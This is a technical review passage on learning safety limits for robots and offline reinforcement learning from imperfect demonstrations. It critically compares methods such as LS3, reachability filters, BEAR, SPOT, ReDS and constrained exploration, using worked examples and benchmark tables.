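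In their navigation task, each planning step works as follows.

1. The encoder turns the current image into a latent state.
2. The planner samples 1,000 sequences of five actions and imagines the outcome of each one 20 times.
3. It effectively discards sequences that probably do not end in the safe set, as well as those with more than a 20% chance of violating a constraint along the way.
4. It ranks the rest by predicted reward, keeps the best 100, samples new sequences around them and repeats the process for five rounds.
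5. The robot executes the first action of the best sequence, takes a new image and starts again.

The obvious way to train the safe-set classifier is to label states from successful trips 1 and all others 0. But a trip that fails at the end may have passed through perfectly good states. LS3 instead trains its classifier f toward the target

f(sₜ) = max{ 1 if sₜ lies on a successful trip and 0 otherwise, γ f(sₜ₊₁) }.

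With γ = 0.9, if a failed trip passes through a state that the classifier rates 1, the state before it gets a target of 0.9 and the one before that 0.81. The reasoning is that a state is probably safe if the next one is. Without this recursion, LS3 learned more slowly on a reaching task and did much worse on a pushing task.

LS3 needs examples of violations as well as successful demonstrations. It has no formula for checking whether an imagined state violates a constraint, so a network must learn to recognize violations from examples. For the navigation and reaching tasks, the team collected 50 successful demonstrations and 50 trips that broke a constraint. For the pushing task, in which a robot pushes three blocks without knocking them off a table, they collected 500 successful demonstrations and 300 random or violating trips.

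The table gives success and violation rates over all of training, averaged over ten random seeds. SACfD clones the demonstrations, then explores with a penalty for violations. The recovery version adds a learned policy for steering away from violations. AWAC learns from all the recorded data before it starts to practice.

| Method | Reaching: success | Reaching: violations | Pushing: success | Pushing: violations |
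|---|---|---|---|---|
| LS3 | 87.0% | 10.2% | 64.8% | 10.7% |
| LS3 without the safe set | 73.6% | 24.7% | 36.6% | 12.2% |
| SACfD | 50.2% | 14.6% | 42.5% | 3.3% |
| SACfD with recovery | 47.3% | 14.2% | 46.6% | 5.4% |
| AWAC | 25.5% | 39.8% | 0.6% | 13.8% |

In the navigation task, LS3 succeeded on 98.8% of trips and broke a constraint on 0.5%, compared with 81.8% and 1.9% without the safe set. The safe set clearly helps the robot finish, but its effect on constraint violations is less consistent, since the difference on the pushing task is within the margin of error.

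SACfD also broke constraints less than a third as often as LS3 on that task. Wilcox and colleagues explain that the weaker methods seldom got far enough to be near a violation. This is probably only part of the explanation, because SACfD still succeeded about two thirds as often as LS3.

The team then tested LS3 on a physical da Vinci robot, which had to guide one end of a cable to a target without letting the cable or the arm touch an obstacle. They collected 420 successful demonstrations, all of which took a wide path around the obstacle, and 150 partly random trajectories. Over three training runs, LS3 soon became faster than the demonstrations. SACfD and its recovery version failed to learn the task and violated constraints more often.

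### Guarantees lost to approximation

Rosolia and Borrelli's proofs require an exact model and plans that always end exactly on a recorded state. SAVED and LS3 meet neither condition. A state close to a recorded success may lie on the other side of a wall, and a classifier can highly rate a state from which nobody has ever finished. Wilcox and colleagues found that when the threshold for the safe set was too high, the planner exploited such errors and performed worse.

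LS3 also relaxes its limit when no sampled plan meets it. The threshold starts at 0.8 in most tasks, and after each failed search the algorithm multiplies it by 0.8 and searches again. The limit is therefore weakest when the robot cannot find a way back. Thananjeyan and colleagues leave safety guarantees for SAVED to future work, so the evidence for both methods is experimental.

### Staying where the policy recognizes its goal

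Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, build a safe set that needs neither a model of the dynamics nor examples of failure. It is for a camera-guided policy that somebody has already trained on demonstrations. They shift and rotate the demonstrated poses of the robot's arm, render what its camera would see from each new pose x, and compute

h(x) = (how well the goal is in view) × (how closely the view resembles the demonstrations).

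They measure resemblance with the policy's own image network. Where h is high, the goal is in view and the image is similar to those the policy was trained on. A recovery controller then changes the policy's actions as little as possible while keeping the arm inside this region. The controller relies on Mitio Nagumo's 1942 theorem that a system stays inside a set if its velocity at every point on the boundary points inward or along the boundary.

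In one test, a Franka robot arm trained on 40 demonstrations sorted candy. The recovery controller raised one policy's success rate from 60% to 87%. When the team started the arm from unfamiliar positions, disturbed it partway through and added new objects to the scene, the controller raised the same policy's success rate from 42% to 84%.

Ahmed and colleagues aim for what they call an "execution guarantee". In their formal definition, a policy that stays in the region always reaches the goal eventually. But roughly one run in seven still failed on the real robot, so the results show a large improvement, not a guarantee. The region also describes where the policy is competent, which doesn't mean that it is harmless there. An arm with a clear, familiar view of its target may still knock over a glass on the way. The method assumes that no new obstacle blocks the view of the goal, and it doesn't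 model whether a grasp will work.

### Failed states and doomed states

These safe sets are all built outward from success, whereas control theorists more often work backward from failure. They distinguish the *failure set*, where something has already gone wrong, from the *unsafe set*, which also includes every state from which failure is inevitable.

Suppose a cart moves toward a wall at three cells per step and can reduce its speed by one before each move. If it brakes every time, it travels two more cells, then one, and stops. It therefore stops with one cell to spare if it starts four cells from the wall, but it can't avoid hitting the wall if it starts two cells away.

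Reachability analysis finds doomed states by calculating the closest that the machine will come to failure if it does everything it can to avoid it. Let ℓ(s) be the margin in state s, negative if the state is a failure. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows action a. The safety value is

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }.

The cart two cells from the wall has a margin of 2 but a value below zero.

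A *barrier function* h does a similar job. It is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and in its simplest form it requires that some action always satisfies

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) h(current state), with α between 0 and 1.

With α = 0.2, h may drop from 10 to 8 in one step, but from 1 only to 0.8, so the machine must approach the boundary more slowly as it gets closer. Distance to the wall is not a valid barrier function for the cart, because at high speed no action can slow the approach enough. A valid one must also depend on speed, so that it accounts for the doomed states.

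*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applies reachability to failures that are easy to see but hard to describe with a formula, such as spilling a bag of candy. The researchers trained a model to predict the effects of actions in a latent space, trained a classifier on images labeled as failures or non-failures, and calculated V using the model's predictions. The resulting *safety filter* predicts the state that would follow each proposed action. It allows the action if V is comfortably above zero in that state, and otherwise substitutes the safest action it can find.

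In a simulated task, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. It could touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have been wrong. In one 28-step recording, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks had just begun to tip, while the failure classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 starting positions, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised safe successes from 64% to 80%. The results of a competing filter, which estimated the risk of failure, depended heavily on its threshold. At the stricter setting, 22% of runs still ended in a toppled block and 70% never finished.

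The candy experiment used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. To produce misleading demonstrations, the team sealed the bag on the inside, so that lifting it from the wrong end looked harmless. A policy cloned from 100 of these demonstrations often spilled candy when the bag was open. The filter reduced spills by 63.6%, which corresponds to a drop from 11 to 4 over 15 runs. It did not interfere with a second policy trained on good demonstrations.

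The filter could correct these demonstrations because it had learned from other data. Its 1,300 training recordings included 1,000 of random movement and 150 in which the candy spilled, and people labeled the failures by hand. Nakamura and colleagues note that any assurance holds only relative to the training data. When they trained the model for a simulated car without any right turns, the filter marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could have avoided the obstacle. This error made the filter too cautious, but gaps in the data could also cause it to miss a danger.

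### Moving a learned limit to another machine

The distinction between failed and doomed states also changes what we should conclude from constraint inference. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that, in the ideal case, these methods use safe demonstrations to recover the full unsafe set, not just the failure set, such as the location of a tree. Control theorists call this full unsafe set the *backward reachable tube*.

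An expert who avoids hitting the tree must also avoid every state from which hitting it is inevitable. Recordings of this expert would therefore look the same as recordings of one who set out to avoid all of those states. A classifier that compares the expert with an unconstrained learner marks as forbidden the states that the learner visits and the expert never does. If the expert visits every safe state at least occasionally, the classifier marks only states where failure has happened or is inevitable.

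Qadri and colleagues checked this with two simulated cars, one agile and one sluggish, avoiding the same round obstacle, with about 200 demonstrations for each car. The forbidden region learned from the sluggish car was larger, and both regions resembled the unsafe sets the team calculated directly. Constraint-inference research often uses agile systems, for which the two sets nearly coincide, so the difference is easy to miss.

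A learned limit therefore depends on the demonstrators' machine as well as the environment. If porters pushing heavily loaded carts begin to brake three meters before a glass door, the learned limit includes that stopping distance, and a light cart given the same limit will avoid space it could safely use.

In the other direction, a limit learned from the light cart covers little more than the door itself. A planner that simulates the heavy cart's braking can still use this limit without loss, but a filter that only checks whether the cart is currently inside the forbidden region would react too late.

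Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations on several machines with different dynamics, learning a limit from each, and keeping only the states that all the limits forbid. The remaining set should be close to the true failure set, but they have not tested the idea.

### Treating unvisited states as unsafe

The proof's main assumption is that the expert visits each safe state at least occasionally. Without it, a method can't distinguish a state the expert avoided from one the expert had no reason to visit. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) relies on a similar assumption to learn a barrier function from expert recordings without safety labels. It treats every state in the expert data as safe and every state the learner visits as unsafe. A network learns to separate the two while respecting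 the barrier condition, and the learner practices until its behavior scores well.

The team tested this idea with a small car that had to reach a goal among obstacles. They added the barrier function to three existing imitation methods, and none of the three collided in simulation. Without it, GAIL collided in 20.5% of runs and MPAIL in 12.3%. The third method, AIRL, had no collisions even without the barrier function, so a lack of collisions does not show that the barrier function was responsible.

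The hardware results are more informative. Over 20 trials each, plain GAIL collided ten times and plain MPAIL six times, and neither reached the goal. With the barrier function, neither collided. MPAIL, which plans ahead, reached the goal 13 times, but GAIL reached it only once. Vishwakarma and colleagues attribute GAIL's low success rate to differences between the simulator and the real world and to its lack of planning. Because GAIL almost never reached the goal, its lack of collisions is weak evidence that the boundary is well placed.

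The premise is doubtful for two reasons. First, as the learner gets better at imitating the expert, it visits the same states, and the training procedure then labels those states both safe and unsafe. Second, in the successful runs, the car had to take paths outside the expert data to get around new obstacles, and the premise, applied strictly, would have forbidden those paths. The car probably managed this because the learner had trained in a simulator with randomly placed walls. If so, much of what the network learned about danger came from the learner's own failures in simulation and could not have come from the expert recordings.

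Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that their method can suppress safe behavior when the expert data covers only a few of the valid strategies. Recordings like those of Fang and colleagues, in which the controller discouraged diagonal movement, probably have this gap.

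## Keeping a policy within the actions people have taken

A machine may also need to avoid an undemonstrated action simply because the recordings don't show how well it works. This is a constant problem in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings without any practice. Unlike behavior cloning, offline reinforcement learning uses the reward recorded at each step, so it can combine the best parts of different recordings and in principle outperform everyone who supplied the data.

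### Value errors that nothing corrects

Most offline algorithms estimate a value Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterward. For each recorded step with reward r and next state s′, they move the estimate toward the target

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

The target depends on the algorithm's own estimates, including estimates for actions that never appear in the recordings. Suppose drivers at the end of a highway ramp often hesitate, which is worth 1, and never continue along the shoulder, which is worth −10. The neural network that estimates Q still outputs a number for the shoulder. If that number is 5, the maximum may then be 5 as well. This error spreads to the values of earlier actions, including ones that thousands of drivers took. If the preceding steps have no reward, the target one step back is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, and the value ten steps back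 is still above 4.5.

Underestimates do less harm than overestimates because taking the maximum tends to exclude them. Even if the network's estimates for ten unseen actions are right on average, the highest of the ten is probably too high.

A machine that practiced, even within limits set by demonstrations, could try the overvalued action, get a poor result and lower the estimate. An offline algorithm never gets this correction. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained a standard algorithm on expert recordings of a simulated running robot. The resulting policies earned negative returns while their estimated values were large and positive, and adding more recordings did not help.

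However, standard algorithms often did well on recordings of a robot moving at random. Random recordings contain every action, so the algorithm estimates few values without any data. Expert recordings contain only good actions, so they give no information about what mistakes lead to. Flawless demonstrations can therefore be worse for this kind of learning than terrible ones. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes overestimating the value of unrecorded actions as the main challenge of the field.

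### Limiting which actions or how often

The usual remedy is to keep the learned policy π near the behavior policy β, the policy that produced the recordings. A distribution constraint keeps the action probabilities themselves close, often by maximizing

(average Q under π) − w × KL(π ‖ β),

a form that is also common in language model training. The weight w sets how much each unit of divergence costs. For fixed values, the best policy is

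π(a) = β(a) exp(Q(a)/w) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A support constraint instead requires π(a) = 0 wherever β(a) is below a threshold ε, and leaves all other probabilities free.

To compare the rules, suppose drivers joining a highway hesitate 90% of the time, merge well 9% of the time and merge dangerously 1% of the time. The true values of these actions are 1, 2 and −10. The table shows the value each rule achieves when the algorithm's estimates are correct, and when its estimate for the dangerous merge is 5 instead of −10.

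| Rule | Earns with correct values | Dangerous merges after the misjudgment | Earns after the misjudgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the drivers | 0.98 | 1% | 0.98 |
| KL penalty, w = 1 | 1.21 | 32% | −2.4 |
| Support limit at 0.5% | 2 | 100% | −10 |
| Support limit at 5% | 2 | 0% | 2 |
| Support limit at 10% | 1 | 0% | 1 |

With correct values, the KL-penalized policy merges well only 21% of the time, because most drivers hesitated. Lowering w to 0.2 raises this to 94%, but then the policy with misjudged values merges dangerously almost every time. Raising w to 5 cuts those dangerous merges to 2%, but good merges with correct values fall to 11%. The 5% support limit does best in both columns, but only because the threshold happens to fall between the frequency of the dangerous merge and that of the more common good merge.

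A fixed cap on the divergence has the same problem. A policy that always merges well has a divergence of ln(1/0.09) ≈ 2.4 from the drivers. A cap loose enough to allow that policy would also allow one that merges dangerously about two-thirds of the time.

Han, Afifi and Marot (2026), in *PIQL*, give a general ceiling on improvement under such a cap. If the divergence is at most κ in every state and no reward exceeds R, then

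(return of π) ≤ (return of β) + R√κ / (√2 (1 − γ)²).

Because of the square root, doubling the possible gain requires four times the divergence. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025) state a similar limit on the gain for several other measures of divergence in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that if the data is poor overall, a learner can therefore stay far from optimal even when the data includes the best behavior.

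Limiting a policy's KL divergence from the behavior policy rules out unseen actions, but limiting some other measures of distance does not. *ReFORM* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. However tight the limit, some policy meets it while taking an action that the behavior policy never takes.

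### An error bound for the threshold

Kumar and colleagues analyzed the choice of threshold for their algorithm, BEAR. Let Π be the set of policies that the limit permits. As training continues, the average gap between the value of the learned policy and that of the best possible policy is eventually at most

γ/(1 − γ)² × [ C(Π) × δ̄ + ((1 − γ)/γ) × α(Π) ].

The bound has three ingredients:

- δ̄ is the error from fitting the values. It averages, over the recorded states, the largest expected error that any permitted policy would meet there.
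- C(Π) measures how far permitted policies can stray into states that the recordings seldom contain. It equals 1 if the behavior policy is the only permitted policy, and it can be infinite if permitted policies reach states with no data.
- α(Π) is the most that the limit can cost in a single step by excluding good actions.

For a support limit with threshold ε, Kumar and colleagues also prove that

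C(Π_ε) ≤ C(β) × [ 1 + γ(1 − ε) / ((1 − γ) f(ε)) ],

where f(ε) is how often the data visits the rarest state that permitted policies can reach. Raising the threshold removes rare actions and, with them, some of the rare states they lead to. This reduces the first term of the error bound, since f(ε) rises or stays the same. But α(Π) can only stay the same or grow. In the merging example, it is zero at a threshold of 5% and about 1 at 10%, where the limit excludes the good merge.

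The bound explains the trade-off but is too loose to predict performance, because the factor in front is 9,900 when γ = 0.99. Engineers also can't use it to choose a threshold, because α(Π) depends on the true values of actions, which the algorithm is meant to learn.

### Measuring support from samples

In practice β is unknown, so an algorithm has to estimate which actions it supports. BEAR uses *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance that needs only samples of actions. Let k(x, y) be the similarity of two actions, close to 1 for nearly identical actions and close to 0 for very different ones. Given one sample from the recordings and another from the policy, then

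MMD² = (average k within the first sample) + (average k within the second) − 2 × (average k between the samples).

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two samples is zero if they are identical and grows as they become less similar. BEAR looks for the policy with the highest estimated value among those whose average MMD from the data is at most 0.05.

MMD compares whole distributions, so it does not obviously measure support. Kumar and colleagues relied on numerical simulations in which, with small samples, the MMD between two distributions was close to what it would have been if the first were spread evenly over its support. Samples of four or five actions worked slightly better than samples of ten, which fits this pattern.

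But frequencies still matter. In the merging example, suppose k is 1 for two maneuvers of the same kind and 0 otherwise. With large samples, the squared distance from the drivers is about 0.02 for always hesitating, 1.6 for always merging well and 1.8 for always merging dangerously. The measure barely distinguishes the good merge from the dangerous one, and it strongly favors hesitation. BEAR was designed for continuous movements, where similarity fades gradually, so this is an extreme case.

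Kumar and colleagues tested BEAR on recordings from random, half-trained and near-optimal policies. On recordings from half-trained policies, which they used to represent imperfect demonstrations, BEAR clearly outperformed a standard algorithm and an earlier method that mostly imitated the data. A version that used KL divergence instead of MMD did well on near-optimal recordings but worse on half-trained ones, even after careful tuning. BEAR's performance still sometimes declined during long training runs.

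Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, later found that BEAR excluded unseen actions only loosely. Their own method, SPOT, estimates the probability density of each action directly with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the recorded actions. They start from an explicit threshold: in every state s, the chosen action π(s) must satisfy

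log β(π(s)|s) > log ε.

Enforcing this in every state is impractical, since there may be infinitely many states. Wu and colleagues therefore require it only on average, and then turn the requirement into a penalty. The policy they train maximizes the average of

Q(s, π(s)) + λ log β(π(s)|s).

This formula no longer has a threshold, and it favors common actions over rare ones even when both are well within the support. In the merging example with λ = 1, hesitation scores 1 + ln 0.9 ≈ 0.9 and the good merge scores 2 + ln 0.09 ≈ −0.4, so the policy hesitates. With correct values, it merges well only if λ is below about 0.43. If the dangerous merge is misjudged as worth 5, no λ makes the policy merge well. It merges dangerously when λ is below about 0.89 and hesitates when λ is above that.

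SPOT nevertheless performed well on D4RL, the standard collection of offline datasets. Its scores on nine locomotion datasets, averaged over ten random seeds, summed to 773.0, while the best earlier method in the comparison totaled 698.5. However, Wu and colleagues chose λ by testing policies in the simulator, which is impossible with only recordings.

### When people agree in some places and vary in others

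A single penalty weight applies equally in every state, but people's behavior varies more in some states than in others. *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses driving as an example. Nearly everyone stops at a red light, but people join a highway in many different ways, some of them hesitant or dangerous. A learner should stay close to what drivers do at the light but be free to choose among their behaviors on the ramp.

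The team illustrated the problem with a simple maze of narrow hallways and wide rooms. The recorded behavior was consistent in the hallways, where a wrong move hits a wall, and almost aimless in the rooms. Two algorithms with distribution constraints copied the aimless movement and got stuck in the rooms, even after tuning. With a weaker constraint, they ran into the hallway walls.

Singh and colleagues also prove more generally that when the policy's divergence from β varies widely between states, even the best single weight may allow only a small improvement at any required level of safety. Their measure of this variation counts states with little data more heavily. Safety here means not doing much worse than the behavior policy, rather than avoiding physical harm.

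Their remedy modifies conservative Q-learning (CQL), an algorithm that lowers the estimated values of actions the current policy favors and raises those of recorded actions. In effect, CQL subtracts

w × [π(a)/β(a) − 1]

from the value of each action at each update. Consider a policy that hesitates half the time and merges well the other half. CQL subtracts 4.6w from the value of merging well and adds 0.44w to the value of hesitating. With w = 1, that easily outweighs the true difference of 1 between them.

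Singh and colleagues' method, ReDS, trains an additional policy ρ to imitate the recorded actions, giving the most weight to those with low estimated values. CQL lowers only the values of the current policy's actions, whereas ReDS splits this reduction equally between those actions and the ones ρ takes. The estimated values of frequent but poor actions, such as hesitating, are therefore raised much less. Where the recorded behavior is narrow, ρ changes little, and the penalty again holds the policy close to the data.

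The main test used a simulated four-legged robot in a medium and a large maze. In the "noisy" datasets, the amount of random variation differed between parts of the maze. In the "biased" datasets, the robot favored certain routes. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), another algorithm in the comparison, learns values only from recorded actions.

| Dataset | ReDS | CQL | IQL | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, noisy | 73 | 55 | 44 | 0 |
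| Medium, biased | 74 | 73 | 48 | 0 |
| Large, noisy | 53 | 42 | 39 | 0 |
| Large, biased | 45 | 50 | 41 | 0 |

ReDS helped most on the noisy datasets, where the amount of variation in behavior differed most from state to state, as the theory predicts. On the biased datasets, it scored one point above CQL in one comparison and five points below in the other. Each score averages only three random seeds, so neither difference means much. Singh and colleagues also picked the best checkpoint of every run by testing checkpoints in the simulator, which makes all the methods look better than they would in real use.

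BEAR also uses a support constraint, but it scored zero on every dataset. The results are therefore evidence for ReDS's way of loosening the constraint, not for support constraints in general. On six standard locomotion datasets, where behavior varies much more evenly, ReDS totaled 550.3 and CQL 523.5, a gain of about 5%. All of this data came from simulated policies, so it remains uncertain how unevenly real drivers' behavior varies.

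### Support-only and adjustable limits

Later researchers tried to remove the remaining bias toward common actions. In *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a grid in which the recorded policy chose the correct move less often as it neared the goal. A KL-penalized learner also became less reliable near the goal. SPOT stayed reliable closer to the goal, but failed where a bad move had become common.

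The OSC method applies a fixed penalty only to actions below the density threshold. In the merging example with a 5% threshold, any penalty above 3 makes the policy merge well, even if the dangerous merge is misjudged as worth 5. OSC scored a total of 818.2 on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 773.0 for SPOT. On six maze datasets, it scored 374.3, slightly below IQL's 378.6.

With a sharp cutoff, a small error in the density estimate can add or remove the whole penalty. OSC often did poorly with the type of estimator that SPOT uses, so Gao, Guo and colleagues used a diffusion model instead, which generates actions by gradually removing noise and fits complicated distributions better. Results still depended on the threshold, because a loose one admitted actions with unreliable values and a strict one excluded some of the best actions.

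ReFORM, a method from Zhang and colleagues, avoids both the threshold and the penalty. It first trains a cloned policy that turns a random point in a ball into an action, then trains a second network to choose the point. Whichever point the second network chooses, the result is an action that the clone could have produced. ReFORM used the same settings on all 40 simulated tasks and outperformed its competitors, which the team tuned separately.

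This removes a setting that is hard to choose without a simulator, but it permits everything the clone can produce, including the 1% of dangerous merges. The mapping from ball to actions is also continuous, so if half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the clone can't produce both actions without also producing some in between. Those in-between actions should be rare in the clone, but the second network can still select them if their estimated values are high.

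Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, treat the different constraints as settings of a single dial. For fixed values, their policy is

π(a) ∝ β(a)^ρ × exp(Q(a)/w),

where the exponent ρ, unrelated to the policy ρ in ReDS, is the dial. At ρ = 1, this is the KL-penalized policy. At ρ = 0, frequencies stop mattering as long as they are above zero, which gives a support constraint. Large values of ρ lead to imitation of the most common actions.

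With w = 1 and correct values, the merging policy merges well 73% of the time at ρ = 0, 21% at ρ = 1 and 0.3% at ρ = 3, which is less often than the drivers do. But at ρ = 0 the policy can take any action with a nonzero probability under β, however rare. If the dangerous merge is misjudged as worth 5, the policy takes it 94% of the time, compared with 32% at ρ = 1. Han, Fang and colleagues' algorithm, ACPO, adjusts ρ during training to keep the average log probability of the policy's actions under β above a target. It typically moves ρ toward imitation early on, when the values are least reliable, and back later.

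ACPO scored 802.7 on the nine locomotion datasets, more than any method it was compared with. OSC, which was not in the comparison, scored higher. ACPO did better against other methods on NeoRL2, a newer benchmark with limited data from simulated tasks such as industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare. Over seven datasets and three seeds, it totaled 512.2, compared with 426.2 for the recorded behavior and 448.6 for the best other method in its comparison. PIQL, which reweights recorded actions so that their original frequencies matter less, totaled 471.9 on the same datasets. Both ACPO and PIQL scored below the recorded behavior on one dataset, SafetyHalfCheetah.

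Others question whether the support is the right boundary. Mao and colleagues permit any action within a certain distance of a recorded one, which avoids modeling β. They make the distance larger around poor actions and smaller around good ones, so that the search extends further where the demonstrator did worse. They prove that these neighborhoods approximate the support if there are enough recorded actions in a state, but halving the distance multiplies the number required by at least 2^d for actions with d dimensions, or 128 for a robot arm with seven joints.

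Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood*, argue that existing constraints are often too tight. They train the value estimates to generalize smoothly to actions between and slightly beyond the recorded ones, and prove that the estimates for those actions approximate the true values. *LASER* (2026) addresses the opposite danger, that a policy can exploit sharp errors in the estimated values even for actions the data covers. It rewards the policy for spreading its choices over several actions, which makes it depend less on any one estimate.

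### Reliable estimates and safe actions

Mao and colleagues justify the support constraint on the grounds that nobody can reliably assess actions outside the support. The constraint therefore marks where value estimates can be trusted, not which actions are physically safe or morally acceptable.

If the merging example is changed so that 9% of drivers merge dangerously and 1% merge well, a support limit at 5% permits the dangerous merge and forbids the good one. The policy may still do reasonably well. With many dangerous merges on record, the algorithm has probably learned that they are worth −10, so the policy hesitates. Offline reinforcement learning benefits from having harmful actions in the support because it can learn from their recorded consequences to avoid them.

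A support constraint protects against bad demonstrated actions only if the reward identifies them as bad. If the reward measures only travel time, a dangerous merge may score well, and recording more of these merges reinforces the error. The constraint still allows the merge because it is common in the data. The constraint can also exclude an action that prevents harm. If 99 drivers in 100 slam on the brakes when a tire bursts and one steers to the roadside, a 5% frequency cutoff excludes the better response.

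DexDICE's support limit carries information about safety only because people first picked out the safe recordings, so a support limit based on unsorted recordings wouldn't carry that information.

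## Using demonstrations to guide exploration

Unlike an offline algorithm, a machine that can practice can correct its errors, but it learns little unless some attempts succeed. Many robot tasks have a *sparse reward*, which *FlashRFCL* (2026) defines as 1 when an action leads to a success state and 0 otherwise. If the hospital cart picks one of four directions at random at each step, it has about a one-in-a-billion chance of following all 15 steps of corridor B. Until the cart reaches the ward, every policy it has tried has a return of zero, so the algorithm can't rank them. Language models have the same problem with questions they never answer correctly.

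Demonstrations can lead the learner to its first reward. The difficulty is using flawed demonstrations for this purpose without keeping their flaws.

### Pretraining and penalties

One older remedy is to clone the demonstrations first and then switch to ordinary reinforcement learning. After the switch, nothing keeps the policy near the states where reward is likely, and a few bad updates can undo what it learned from cloning. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with several newer variations on this idea, which mix demonstrations into the practice data, let a cloned policy propose actions, or learn corrections to a cloned policy.

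Another remedy is a permanent penalty for departing from the demonstrations. The learner maximizes

G(π) − λ × D(ρ_π, ρ_E),

where G(π) is the expected return, ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the demonstrator, D is some measure of the discrepancy between them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Early in training, when the return is zero everywhere, the penalty gives the learner a direction to move in.

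Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance*, show why penalizing the learner for differing from the demonstrator goes wrong later in training. At the best policy, a small change in behavior barely affects the return. If the demonstrator is optimal, the discrepancy is also lowest there, so the penalized objective peaks at the same policy. With a suboptimal demonstrator, the peak shifts, because a small move toward the demonstrator usually reduces the penalty while barely lowering the return.

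Suppose the cart's best speed is 1.4 meters per second, its return falls with the square of the difference from that speed, and cautious porters drove at 0.6. If the penalty is λ times the squared difference from the porters' speed, the learner settles at

v = (1.4 + 0.6λ) / (1 + λ).

The result is 1.0 for λ = 1 and 1.33 for λ = 0.1. No positive λ gives 1.4, so even if an engineer shrinks λ during training, the porters' speed distorts the result until λ reaches zero.

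### A constraint that stops acting

Jing and colleagues turn the penalty into a constraint. The learner maximizes G(π) subject to D(ρ_π, ρ_E) ≤ d, where d is a tolerance. If the cart's speed may differ from the porters' by up to 1 meter per second, the cart settles at exactly 1.4 meters per second. Within the tolerance, only the reward affects learning.

For D they use maximum mean discrepancy, the sample-based distance that BEAR also uses. Each update k works as follows.

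1. The learner practices with its current policy. From these trips and the demonstrations, it estimates how small changes to the policy would affect the return and the discrepancy.
2. It looks for the change that raises the return most while keeping the discrepancy within dₖ. A separate limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies keeps the change small, since the estimates are reliable only near the current policy.
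3. These calculations are approximate, so the algorithm shortens the step until it meets both limits.
4. If no small change can bring the discrepancy within dₖ, the learner takes a recovery step instead, which ignores the reward and only reduces the discrepancy.
5. The tolerance grows by a fixed fraction ε, so that dₖ₊₁ = dₖ + ε dₖ.

A randomly initialized policy behaves nothing like the demonstrator, so training often begins with recovery steps that only imitate the demonstrator. The learner then seeks reward within a gradually widening region around the demonstrations.

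*Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards using Guidance from Offline Demonstration* (2022) also separates the two aims, but alternates between them. Each update first changes the policy to increase reward and then moves it toward the demonstrator's policy, with a limit on the size of each step.

### Six tasks with one flawed trajectory each

Jing and colleagues tested their method on six simulated control tasks. They made the rewards sparse, for example by giving a reward of 1 only after a robot had moved a certain distance. For each task, they used a single trajectory from a half-trained policy as the demonstration. The table shows average scores under the original, more detailed rewards. The penalty column gives the best of three variants, one of which shrank λ during training.

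| Task | Demonstration | Reward only | Imitation only | Pretraining | Best penalty | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 81 | −1 | 83 | 83 | 79 | 83 |
| Double pendulum | 1,488 | 303 | 218 | 8,929 | 1,903 | 9,331 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 970 | 17 | 119 | 1,356 | 1,225 | 2,330 |
| Walker (two legs) | 1,844 | 2 | 9 | 2,607 | 286 | 3,484 |
| HalfCheetah (runner) | 2,110 | 979 | 162 | 3,832 | 2,802 | 4,107 |
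| Ant (four legs) | 1,942 | −2,333 | 968 | −5,377 | −69 | 2,646 |

The constraint method outscored the demonstration on every task. On Ant, it was the only method that outscored the demonstration, and all three penalty variants scored below zero.

Pretraining is usually underrated in this comparison. It beat both the demonstration and every penalty variant on five tasks, so imitating the demonstration at the start and then discarding it usually worked better than applying a lasting penalty. The constraint's advantage over pretraining was large on Hopper, Walker and Ant but small or absent on the other three tasks.

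Another result suggests that the shifted peak is only part of the explanation. On HalfCheetah, the team gradually replaced the flawed data with data from a fully trained policy. The constraint method stayed ahead of pretraining and a penalty method even when all the data came from that policy. The team argues that penalizing deviation from an optimal demonstrator does no harm, so some of the advantage probably comes from how the method optimizes.

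### How much tolerance

The case for the constraint relies on a proposition that some finite tolerance always admits the best policy. This is true but weak, because a large enough tolerance admits every policy. With the similarity function that Jing and colleagues use, the maximum mean discrepancy between two distributions can never exceed √2 ≈ 1.41, so a tolerance of 1.5 excludes nothing. The proposition does not show that a tolerance small enough to be useful admits the best policy, and it gives no way to find one.

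The constraint preserves the optimum only if the tolerance is wide enough to include it. A tighter tolerance shifts the solution away from the optimum, as the penalty does. For example, a cart that may differ from the porters' speed by only 0.3 meters per second settles at 0.9 meters per second, the same speed that a penalty with λ ≈ 1.67 would produce.

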